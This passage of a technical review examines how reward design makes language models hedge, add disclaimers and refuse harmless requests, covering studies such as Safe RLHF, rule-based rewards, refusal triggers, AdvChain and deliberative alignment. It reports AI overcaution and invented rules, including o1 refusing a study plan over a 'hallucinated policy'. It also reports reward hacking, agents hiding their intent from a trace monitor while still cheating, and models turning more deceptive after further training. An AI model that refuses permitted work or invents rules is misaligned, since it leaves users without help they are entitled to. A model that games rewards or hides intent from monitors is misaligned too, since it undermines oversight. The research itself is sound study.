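Removing too many hedges can lead users to trust answers they should check. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants decided whether to trust an AI assistant's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that stressed certainty, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

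Needless hedges harmed participants' later choices less than false confidence did. When the assistant hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds, participants made the best choice in 66% of those five rounds and 98% of later rounds. When it was confidently wrong five times instead, they made the best choice in 76% of those rounds and 86% of later ones. The exact numbers are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people.

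### Judges that mark hedges up

Graders that look for false statements can have the opposite bias. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers about images from a small vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used fixed rules to turn phrases such as "there is" into "there appears to be", then added a stock opening and an empty closing sentence, leaving the factual claims unchanged.

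| Judge | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

All three judges gave the rewritten answers higher scores. They also flagged one to three fewer of them, out of 96, as containing invented details. The rewriting added filler as well as hedges, so it is unclear from this test how much of the increase in scores came from the hedges.

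The researchers next looked at a large set of preference labels based on ratings by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. To limit the influence of length, they compared only pairs of responses whose word counts differed by no more than 15%. The preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges, 1.48 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected responses.

They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train LLaVA on this judge's labels. DPO makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. Hedging increased on all three tests.

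| Test | Hedges before | Hedges after | Responses with a hedge, before | Responses with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

These are raw counts, so longer responses after training may explain part of the rise. Some of the hedges may also have been appropriate, since the judges found invented details in more than half of LLaVA's original answers. But the labels' preference for hedges depended on the grader. When the researchers instead labelled pairs by how well the model's internal features for the response matched those for the image, preferred responses contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones.

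A small bias of this kind can have a large effect on training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. If a judge rates hedged answers just 0.01 higher than equally good plain ones, GRPO can treat the plain ones as if they were wrong. The bias matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good, because larger differences in quality would outweigh it.

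Some developers now penalise hedging explicitly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long image captions, using Gemini 3 Pro to check each disputed claim against the image. A caption that says "possibly a red car" is harder to mark wrong than one that says "a red car". The judge's instructions therefore count a hedge as an error when the image is clear. As a further safeguard, the method multiplies the reward by

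e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A caption may contain a few hedges without penalty, and the number allowed depends on the caption's length. Each extra hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, so three of them reduce a reward of 0.80 to 0.59.

With this penalty, hedges made up 0.89% of the words in the captions, compared with 1.75% without it, or about two hedges instead of four in a 250-word caption. Captions averaged 1.52 invented details and 0.80 missing facts with the penalty, compared with 1.60 and 0.76 without it. Halving the hedges made little difference to accuracy or coverage, which suggests that many of them were unnecessary. The comparison does not show how much of the hedging the judge had caused, because it does not include the rate before reinforcement learning.

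The graders' tasks explain the contrast with the older reward model better than a change over time alone, because *One Bias After Another* also found a bias against hedges in 2026. A hedge can make an answer look weak to a grader judging which answer is more helpful, but it can protect the answer from being marked wrong by a grader checking for false claims. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the task, since they also used different models and kinds of question.

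### How penalties could overshoot

Developers have good reasons to penalise falsehoods and flattery. But a grader often cannot tell whether a qualification was necessary, so the penalties could also teach a model to qualify every claim.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is still 3, but a lenient grader gives a hedged right answer the full 1 point and treats a hedged wrong answer as an abstention, which scores 0. At 70% confidence, a hedged answer scores 0.7 on average and a plain one −0.2. Even at 99% confidence, the hedged answer scores 0.99 and the plain one 0.96. Hedging removes the penalty without reducing the credit for a right answer, so the model scores highest on average by hedging every answer that has any chance of being wrong.

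A small penalty for hedging would not solve the problem. If the grader deducts 0.1 points for hedging on a right answer, hedging still raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 97%. To get unhedged answers at 90% confidence, the grader would have to deduct more than 0.33 points.

A penalty for flattery could work in the same way. If a user makes a true claim and the model simply agrees, a judge that cannot check the claim might mistake the agreement for flattery. If the judge makes this mistake 5% of the time and deducts 1 point each time, plain agreement loses 0.05 points on average. If it deducts only 0.02 points for a needless caveat, the model scores higher on average by writing "That's broadly right, but it's more complicated than that."

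Penalties can also make a model too cautious in other ways. In the puzzle experiment, strong penalties made the model abstain on easy questions, at least for a time. When *ClaimDiff-RL* increased the penalties for more serious errors, invented details fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption, but missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92. Both models avoided errors by saying less, so neither result shows that penalties also make a model hedge what it does say.

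*Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that correcting one bias in a reward redirects training towards other biases. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 fit this pattern, since sycophancy fell while discouragement rose slightly and staff complained of needless hedging. But many things changed between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, so the timing is weak evidence that correcting sycophancy caused the other problems.

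There is also evidence against the idea that penalties for falsehood generally make models hedge too much. Many reward models give hedged answers lower scores, which would offset such a penalty in the same training run. Opus 5 too often sounded more certain than its reasoning justified. If penalties do cause reflexive hedging, it is probably only when they outweigh the preference for direct answers.

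Users have noticed something like the predicted habit. Horn complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (November 2026) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add caveats or minor disagreements to claims that need neither. Horn quotes Claude Opus 5.5 as rejecting a literal claim but allowing that "a weaker version of it is plausible and worth taking seriously". Horn says such language appears constantly and has little to do with whether the claim is true.

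Horn suggests the cause could be an attempt to avoid sycophancy, imitation of how knowledgeable people talk, or a direct reward for caveats in reinforcement learning. These are one user's guesses, based on an impression and a single quotation. Many claims people put to a chatbot are partly wrong, and needless caveats may be easier to remember than useful ones.

A proper test would count the caveats a model adds to claims known to be entirely correct. Researchers could train copies of the model that differ only in the penalty for flattery. If these caveats became more common as the penalty rose, that would be strong evidence that the penalty overshoots. If they were already common before reinforcement learning and the penalty made no difference, the model probably learned them from its example texts.

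Horn's three explanations also lead to different predictions. If the model is avoiding sycophancy, it should add more caveats when users present a claim as their own than when they quote it from a textbook. If it is imitating knowledgeable writers, the source of the claim should matter less. If judges reward caveats directly, they should score the same correct answer higher with an empty caveat than without one.

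## How weighing harmlessness against helpfulness produces refusals and disclaimers

A model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by hedging, and the penalty for a harmful one by refusing or adding a warning. How often it refuses or adds a warning when a request is harmless depends partly on how the developer combines helpfulness and harmlessness in the reward.

### Three ways to combine the two aims

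*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method, in which Anthropic trained one reward model on two sets of comparisons. The reward model learned to give each response a single score. For the first set, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

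Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind, so the two aims conflicted in this data. Larger reward models did better on the mixture. When the harmlessness comparisons counted ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

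Many of the early chatbots trained on such scores overreacted to anything sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The reply "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on any provocative prompt, and a model only has to recognise such prompts to use it. Because the crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, the data also contained little information about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

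Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with an AI model's judgements, based on general written principles. The next change was to keep the two scores separate. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a safe one. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. To do this, it scores each response as

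reward − λ × cost

The software raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. Harmlessness therefore gets more weight while the model's responses are too harmful on average, and less once they are within the limit.

A model can satisfy a limit on average cost while still producing some seriously harmful responses. If nine responses have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and prevents it by counting negative costs as zero. This change should also reduce needless caution, because the original rule can still reward making a safe response safer whenever λ, the weight on cost, is above zero.

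*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters alone and weighs reward against cost as the model writes.

The third approach, rule-based rewards, adds weighted scores for individual written rules to an ordinary helpfulness score. Mu and colleagues took four sample responses to each prompt, such as a good refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content, and adjusted the weights until better responses generally outscored worse ones by a clear margin. The table gives the results of their human evaluation.

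| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The first model trained on human safety labels did far worse than the one in the table and refused every harmless test prompt. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model's data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety labels made up only 1% of its data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a badly rated refusal to every harmless prompt. OpenAI later used deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models to reason about the written policy itself.

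### When refusing earns the higher score

Suppose that helping with a harmless request earns 1, helping with a harmful one costs 9, and refusing earns 0. If q is the chance that a request is harmful, helping earns on average

(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q

Suppose a model earns 1 point for helping with a harmless request, loses C points for helping with a harmful one, and gets 0 for refusing. If q is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected reward for helping is above zero only when q is below 1 / (1 + C). This limit is 10% when C is 9 and 1% when C is 99. A model with a 1% limit refuses a request that has a 5% chance of being harmful, although 95 of every 100 people who send it mean no harm. For those users this is over-refusal, but it maximises the expected reward.

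A developer can raise the limit by also charging for needless refusals. If refusing a harmless request costs r, the limit becomes

(1 + r) / (1 + r + C)

If a helpful answer earns a reward of 1, a harmful answer incurs a penalty of C = 9, and needless refusals carry no penalty, the model should help up to a 10% chance of harm. Adding a penalty of r = 1 for needless refusals raises that limit to about 18%. Adding a bonus of 1 for refusing harmful requests instead lowers it to about 9%.

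The mix of training prompts also matters, because the model learns from it how often a given wording signals harm. Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of safety prompts that called for a firm refusal and safety prompts that called for help. When they varied this ratio, they found a clear tradeoff between safety and over-refusal. Suppose half of a model's training prompts are harmful, compared with one in 100 in ordinary use. This divides the odds of harm by 99, so wording with odds of 1 to 9 in training has odds of 1 to 891 in use. A model that learned to refuse at a 10% chance of harm would still refuse that wording in use, where only about one in 900 such requests is harmful.

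Under GRPO, the proportion of harmful prompts can matter more than the size of the penalty for helping with them. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so for a harmful prompt each response is either a refusal that scores 0 or help that scores −9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the penalty is 9 or 99. If the model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, it therefore learns to refuse them all when more than about 50% are harmful, with either penalty. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so a larger penalty still has a larger effect.

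### Why disclaimers spread

A model that refuses loses the reward for helping, but one that adds a disclaimer may lose nothing. Suppose a helpfulness grader gives a full answer 1 point with or without a warning, while a safety grader gives it 0.95 with a warning and 0.90 without. The warning then adds 0.05 to the total on every request, however harmless, whereas refusing scores higher than helping only when the chance of harm is high enough.

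GRPO can magnify this small difference, as it can for hedged answers. To remove the incentive, the helpfulness grader would have to deduct more than 0.05 for a needless warning.

Some graders' instructions could encourage disclaimers. The harmlessness judge in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) must consider whether a response gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". An answer about painkiller doses might pass more easily if it ends by telling the reader to see a doctor. Human graders can have similar preferences. When ranking replies to requests about self-harm, some of Mu and colleagues' annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

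In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, two AI judges agreed closely about which responses were refusals but much less about which were harmful. One judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to toxic prompts, and the other found it in 1.12%. They disagreed mainly over responses with partial disclaimers, cautious openings or indirect help, so a disclaimer may sway some judges. None of this shows how many of a model's disclaimers come from rewards, since a model can also copy them from example responses.

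A rule-based reward could deduct points for unnecessary warnings. The penalty would need to depend on the request, because a warning about mixing two medicines, for example, can be the most useful part of an answer.

### Refusals of plainly harmless requests

The threshold does not explain why Llama-2 refused to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", since the chance of harm is close to zero. The model said it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish. These models seem to have learned to associate refusal with certain topics and words as well as with harm.

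Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested one way this could happen. A harmful training prompt usually contains harmless parts too. For example, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" includes a request for help and the making of a video. A model that learns to refuse the whole prompt may associate both with refusal. The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

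One study used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts, removing only the harmful part. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open it and retrieve them legally. The study kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. Before safety training, a version of Llama-3 that had lost most of its refusals rejected 3.6% of these rewrites. After it was trained to imitate refusals of the harmful originals, it rejected all the rewrites. When training also included harmless prompts and gave them most of the weight, it still rejected 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% for much looser paraphrases, so refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training prompts.

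The remedy was to train the model to answer the rewrites. The table compares 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers tried each set with imitation and with reinforcement learning that used a rule-based check for harmful responses.

| Prompts | Original model | Imitation, Alpaca | Imitation, matched | Reward, Alpaca | Reward, matched |
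|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (Koala), refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench hard subset, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts (HEx-PHI), not refused | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

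The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model also helped somewhat more with harmful requests. After imitation, its refusals were still above the original level on every harmless set, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that level.

With Alpaca as the harmless data, the imitation-trained model refused nearly all the mathematics problems, whereas the reward-trained model refused none. Both refused almost every prompt in OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains borderline prompts that merely sound risky. The researchers detected refusals by keyword and tested only small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to other models.

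### Why correct examples may not be enough

Over-refusal can persist even when the training data includes borderline prompts with helpful answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines gradients to find out why. An example's gradient is the set of parameter changes that would most quickly raise the model's error on that example, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

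In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful prompts were much alike and lay mostly along a few directions. The researchers then took borderline harmless prompts and computed one gradient for a refusal and another for the correct, helpful answer. The gradients from harmful prompts resembled the refusal gradients more. After a small training step of size η on harmful prompts, the model's preference for refusing a borderline prompt changes by about

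η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

The dot product measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. If g_harm has a dot product of 0.5 with g_refuse and 0.2 with g_help, the preference for refusing rises by 0.3η. Each update that trains the model to refuse real harm therefore also makes it somewhat more likely to refuse the harmless prompt.

Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions in the harmful prompts' gradients and removes them from the updates for borderline prompts, leaving the updates for harmful prompts unchanged. The training also pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts. The training set had 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts.

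Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 26.5% of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset before this training, 66.0% after ordinary imitation training on the same kinds of examples, and 77.0% after GOAL. On CoCoNot, which supplied no training prompts, the rates were 72.0%, 88.1% and 90.2%. Safety scores on JailbreakBench stayed at 96%. Across three models and five tests of over-refusal, GOAL was best or tied for best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

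So most of the improvement on OR-Bench came from adding borderline prompts with good answers, and GOAL added less. Removing the shared directions without the second part of the training gave 72.0%, which fits the gradient explanation. The experiments trained older models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, by imitation. Reinforcement learning also updates a model with gradients of this kind, weighted by each response's advantage. The same coupling could therefore occur there, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

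### Doubt that grows within a trace

A reasoning model can also start out helping and then reason its way to a refusal. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, studied harmless prompts that DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small distilled model, and a safety-trained version called STAR-1 had refused. They selected traces that began helpfully and had GPT-4o rate each step from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (active help). The first steps averaged above 4.5, but after a passing doubt about safety the ratings kept falling and were often below 2 in the second half of the trace.

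The researchers chose traces that started well and ended in refusal, so the ratings were bound to fall, but the gradualness of the fall is informative. Zhu and colleagues call this a snowball effect and attribute it to safety training that shows the model only flawless traces, with no examples of recovering from a needless doubt.

AdvChain supplies those examples. For 200 harmless prompts, a teacher model edits a helpful trace as follows:

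1. It inserts a passage that mistakes the request for a harmful one and decides to refuse.
2. It adds a passage that recognises the false alarm.
3. It returns to the original reasoning and gives the helpful answer.

Another 800 examples do the reverse for harmful prompts. The trace starts to drift towards helping, then corrects course and ends in a refusal. The table compares the results with those of other safety training methods. All the models in it learned by imitation. RealSafe-R1 learned from 15,000 traces, and STAR-1 and AdvChain from 1,000 each.

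| DeepSeek-R1-7B version | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts refused | HarmBench, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| STAR-1 | 42.0% | 33.3% | 8.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 66.4% | 60.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvChain | 18.0% | 12.7% | 4.5% |

AdvChain made the model much safer while barely increasing over-refusal. When the researchers kept the number of examples fixed but raised the share about needless doubt, the model refused fewer harmless prompts, but attacks succeeded more often. The examples of recovery therefore seem to matter. They teach the model to recheck and correct itself, so a developer who suppressed all second thoughts might also remove the ones that lead back to a helpful answer.

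The refusal rates may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by keyword. Al Hasan and Biswas' audit used an AI judge instead, which found no refusals by DeepSeek-R1-7B on XSTest's harmless prompts.

### Refusal and harm across models

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no linear relationship between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they helped with harmful ones. Across their 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect tradeoff and 0 is no linear relationship. If the models differed only in their refusal thresholds, those that refused more harmless prompts would have helped with fewer harmful ones. The table shows five of the models on OR-Bench.

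| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Models differ in their threshold for refusing and in how well they recognise harm. A lower threshold reduces unsafe responses but increases refusals of harmless prompts, while better recognition can reduce both. A single model can therefore face a tradeoff that disappears when many models are compared. Sonnet 5, for example, refused more harmless prompts and gave fewer unsafe responses when it had claude.ai's system prompt. Across models, Qwen-2.5 does well on both measures and Airavata, a model developed in India, does badly on both, although Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 look like opposite ends of a tradeoff.

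DeepSeek-R1-7B's result is also evidence that a long reasoning trace is not enough to cause over-refusal. The larger DeepSeek-R1-32B refused only 0.1% of the harmless prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal habits are stable within model families and come mainly from the later stages of training, not from architecture or size. Their figures only partly support this, because refusal rates differ widely within the Llama family. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.7% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.3%. Still, the drop between the two 8-billion-parameter models suggests that developers can greatly reduce over-refusal without making a model larger.

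### How much over-refusal to accept

The case for accepting some over-refusal is that a harmful answer can contribute to a death, which is irreversible, while a user whose harmless request is refused can often rephrase it or look elsewhere. A model usually can't verify who is asking, and an attacker can disguise a request and try many times. For instructions that could help someone spread a dangerous pathogen, treating a harmful answer as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal might greatly understate the harm, and turning away 99 honest researchers to stop one attacker might be worth it. Al Hasan and Biswas add that permissive models need stronger moderation elsewhere in the system.

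Refusing can also do harm, although the first calculation above scored it as zero. Someone may go without information about a drug interaction, or a programmer may leave a security hole open. Anthropic makes this point in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. If helping with a harmful request loses 99 points and a needless refusal loses 4, the model should help up to a 4.8% chance of harm instead of 1%. The penalty for helping should also include only the harm that the answer adds, which may be small if the same facts are easy to find.

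These arguments concern requests with a real chance of harm, and the right threshold for refusing them will differ between, say, virology and household chemistry. The case for caution does not justify refusing school mathematics or a question about a Python process, because such refusals prevent no harm. Qwen-2.5-7B's low rates on both measures suggest that developers can remove many of these refusals without making a model less safe.

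## Deliberative alignment and safe completions

With a rule-based reward, a grader scores each response against the developer's safety policy, and the model receives only the score. The model has to infer the rules from many scores, and it may learn something cruder, such as refusing any request that mentions killing. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them in its trace before answering. OpenAI used the method for o1 and its successor o3.

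OpenAI says earlier models made many needless refusals because they had to respond immediately and infer from labelled examples which requests to refuse. A model trained only on refusals of "kill a person" may also refuse "kill a Python process". If it is given the rule against violence toward people and time to apply it, it can determine that the rule doesn't cover the second request.

### Teaching the rules, then removing them

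The training combines imitation with a reward:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts from various safety categories and puts the rules for each prompt's category in the system prompt. The model writes traces that refer to the rules, followed by answers.
3. A judge model that also has the rules scores these responses, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
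4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining traces and answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores the model's new responses against the rules.

In step 4 the prompt no longer contains the rules, so the model must store them in its parameters to reproduce a trace that cites them. It can later recall a rule that isn't in the prompt. Constitutional AI also used written principles, but only to label responses, so the model never learned their text.

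The original paper also reports ablations, experiments that leave out parts of a method. According to its introduction, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, supervising the traces gives the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request, written in a simple cipher, for a payment method the police can't trace. In its trace, o1 decodes the message and calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed". It then writes "Let's check the policy," finds a rule that applies, repeats several times that the request is disallowed, and refuses. The refusal is right, but the policy check confirmed a verdict o1 had already reached, much as a model might recheck a sum it had already got right.

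### Why the judge does not see the trace

The judge reads the traces when it filters examples for imitation, but in reinforcement learning it reads only the prompt and the final answer. Keeping the trace out of the reward preserves it as evidence of what the model is doing. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, explains that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to leave them out of the trace and still act on them. Experiments with agents that cheated at their tasks support this concern. Adding a monitor of the trace to the reward helped at first, but heavier training produced agents that hid their intent and still cheated often.

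Hiding the trace also limits what the reward can correct. Step 5 scores only the final response, so a trace that goes through three irrelevant rules before helping with a recipe earns the same reward as one that helps straight away. The reward therefore doesn't discourage needless consultation of the rules, and it may even encourage it, for the same reason that an outcome reward can encourage needless rechecks.

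Suppose that consulting the rules prevents a harmful answer on 10% of harmful prompts and causes a needless refusal on 2% of harmless ones, and that each kind of error costs one point. If half of the training prompts are harmful, consulting the rules every time raises the average score by

0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04

If only one prompt in 100 is harmful in ordinary use, the same habit lowers the average by about 0.019. A model that can't identify which prompts need the rules will learn to consult them on every prompt, though it would do better in both settings if it could.

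The habit can also fade when training stops rewarding it. Researchers later used deliberative alignment to discourage scheming. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines scheming as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The Decoder reports that one safety-trained model referred to its safety rules less often and acted deceptively more often after further training aimed only at performance.

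### What OpenAI reported for o1

The o1 system card (OpenAI, December 2024) includes a table comparing o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a long reasoning trace. The table also covers o1-preview, an early version of o1.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's standard set, harmless prompts answered | 91% | 93% | 93% |
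| Prompts with images, harmless ones answered | 48% | – | 96% |
| OpenAI's harder set, safe responses | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
| Prompts with images, safe responses | 99% | – | 96% |

The gain in safety on the harder set is large, but the gains on harmless text are small. If OpenAI used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, o1 answered about four more than GPT-4o and about nine fewer than o1-preview. The gain was much larger on harmless requests that included images. GPT-4o failed to help with about half of these and o1 with only 4%, though o1 also gave unsafe responses slightly more often.

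These results show that a model can memorize safety rules and still refuse few harmless requests. But deliberative alignment may not have caused the improvement, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training.

The same system card has an example of the opposite effect. A user asked o1 for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, and the model refused. Its trace mentioned that institutions warn against using AI to cheat, treated an admission essay as a similar case, and included the lines "Hence I should not produce final text. It's doping." OpenAI had no such rule and calls cases like this "hallucinated policies".

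An automated monitor found such cases in 91 of about 102,000 responses by o1-preview to synthetic prompts, or roughly one in 1,100. The monitor screened for deception and flagged these responses because the model had deliberately left something out, so it may have missed cases where an invented rule led to an open refusal or an extra warning.

### Learning from rules without a reward

Open models offer a better test of how learning from written rules affects over-refusal, because researchers can train the same model in different ways. Many open-model projects copy only the imitation stage. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote a policy for each of eight safety categories, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted the training prompts into these categories, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning traces given the matching policy. The STAR-1 models then learned to imitate about 1,000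 of these traces, with no reinforcement learning. In the AdvChain experiments, this training more than doubled a small DeepSeek model's refusals on XSTest.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise with Qwen3 and tested several alternatives in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They wrote 107 safety rules in 21 categories and let the model decide whether to look them up with a tool. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. The over-refusal average covers five tests, including XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench.

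| Version of Qwen3-4B | Added training | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench hard subset, refused | Average over-refusal | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 3.2% | 19.8% | 6.0% | 65.7% |
| Short safety reminder in the prompt | None | 4.4% | 41.9% | 12.5% | 77.9% |
| Lookup tool | None | 10.4% | 79.2% | 23.4% | 92.8% |
| STAR-1 | Imitation | 19.2% | 63.3% | 22.0% | 90.2% |
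| STAR-1 with more harmless examples | Imitation | 16.0% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 83.1% |
| Lookup tool | Imitation | 13.6% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 96.0% |
| Lookup tool | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 98.9% |

The rules themselves can cause refusals. Giving the released model access to them, without changing its parameters, almost quadrupled its average over-refusal. In related tests, every prompt included safety rules or a list of prohibited categories, and the models often matched harmless questions to categories that did not apply. o1 made the same mistake with the study plan, but the rules in that case were not real.

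Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on traces full of rules learns to associate recalling a rule with refusing. Such training can make the association permanent. If the examples all come from sensitive categories, the model also gets little practice in deciding that no rule is relevant. However, the outcome depends on the data. Another imitation method, SafeChain, kept average over-refusal at 8.2% but left the model no safer than before.

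Reinforcement learning removed most of the added refusals, lowering the imitation-trained model's average over-refusal rate from 16.3% to 6.0%, and also made the model safer. On a harmless prompt, a safe answer earned 0.5 points and compliance earned another 1.0, so a needless refusal lost two thirds of the available reward. On a harmful prompt, a safe response earned 1.5 points and an unsafe one earned nothing.

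The final average equals the released model's only because of OR-Bench. On the other four tests, average over-refusal rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, and on XSTest it more than doubled. The harmless training prompts came from the larger OR-Bench collection, so the model had trained on very similar requests. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that judged the tests, also supplied the safety and compliance rewards, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's biases. Even so, the reward reduced refusals on XSTest from 13.6% to 7.6%, well below STAR-1's 19.2%.

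STAR-1 leaves out the stage in which a model loses reward for refusing a harmless request. Its high refusal rates are therefore evidence against imitating rule-filled traces alone, but only weak evidence against the full procedure. These experiments and the o1 results agree better than they first appear to.

### A drift towards consulting the rules

Wang and colleagues noticed that their model looked up the rules more and more often during reinforcement learning. They attribute this to how often lookups appear in the sampled responses. If most responses include a lookup, most updates reinforce lookups, even when direct answers score just as well.

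That explanation conflicts with the earlier 70–30 example, in which a behaviour gained nothing from being common. A steady drift suggests that lookups raised the score, presumably by making refusals of harmful prompts more reliable. The reward deducted 0.4 points for each faulty lookup but nothing for an unnecessary one.

Their remedy gives more weight to whichever choice is rarer in a group. Before any limits on its size, the weight of response i is

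w_i = (G / N_i)^τ / average of (G / N_j)^τ over the group

where G is the number of responses and N_i is the number that made the same choice as response i. Suppose six of eight responses look up a rule and two answer directly. With τ = 1, each lookup gets a weight of 0.67 and each direct answer a weight of 2. A successful direct answer then counts three times as much as an equally successful lookup, and so does an unsuccessful one. The method helps the model learn from a choice it rarely makes, but it still doesn't put a price on consulting the rules.

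### Where the model decides to refuse

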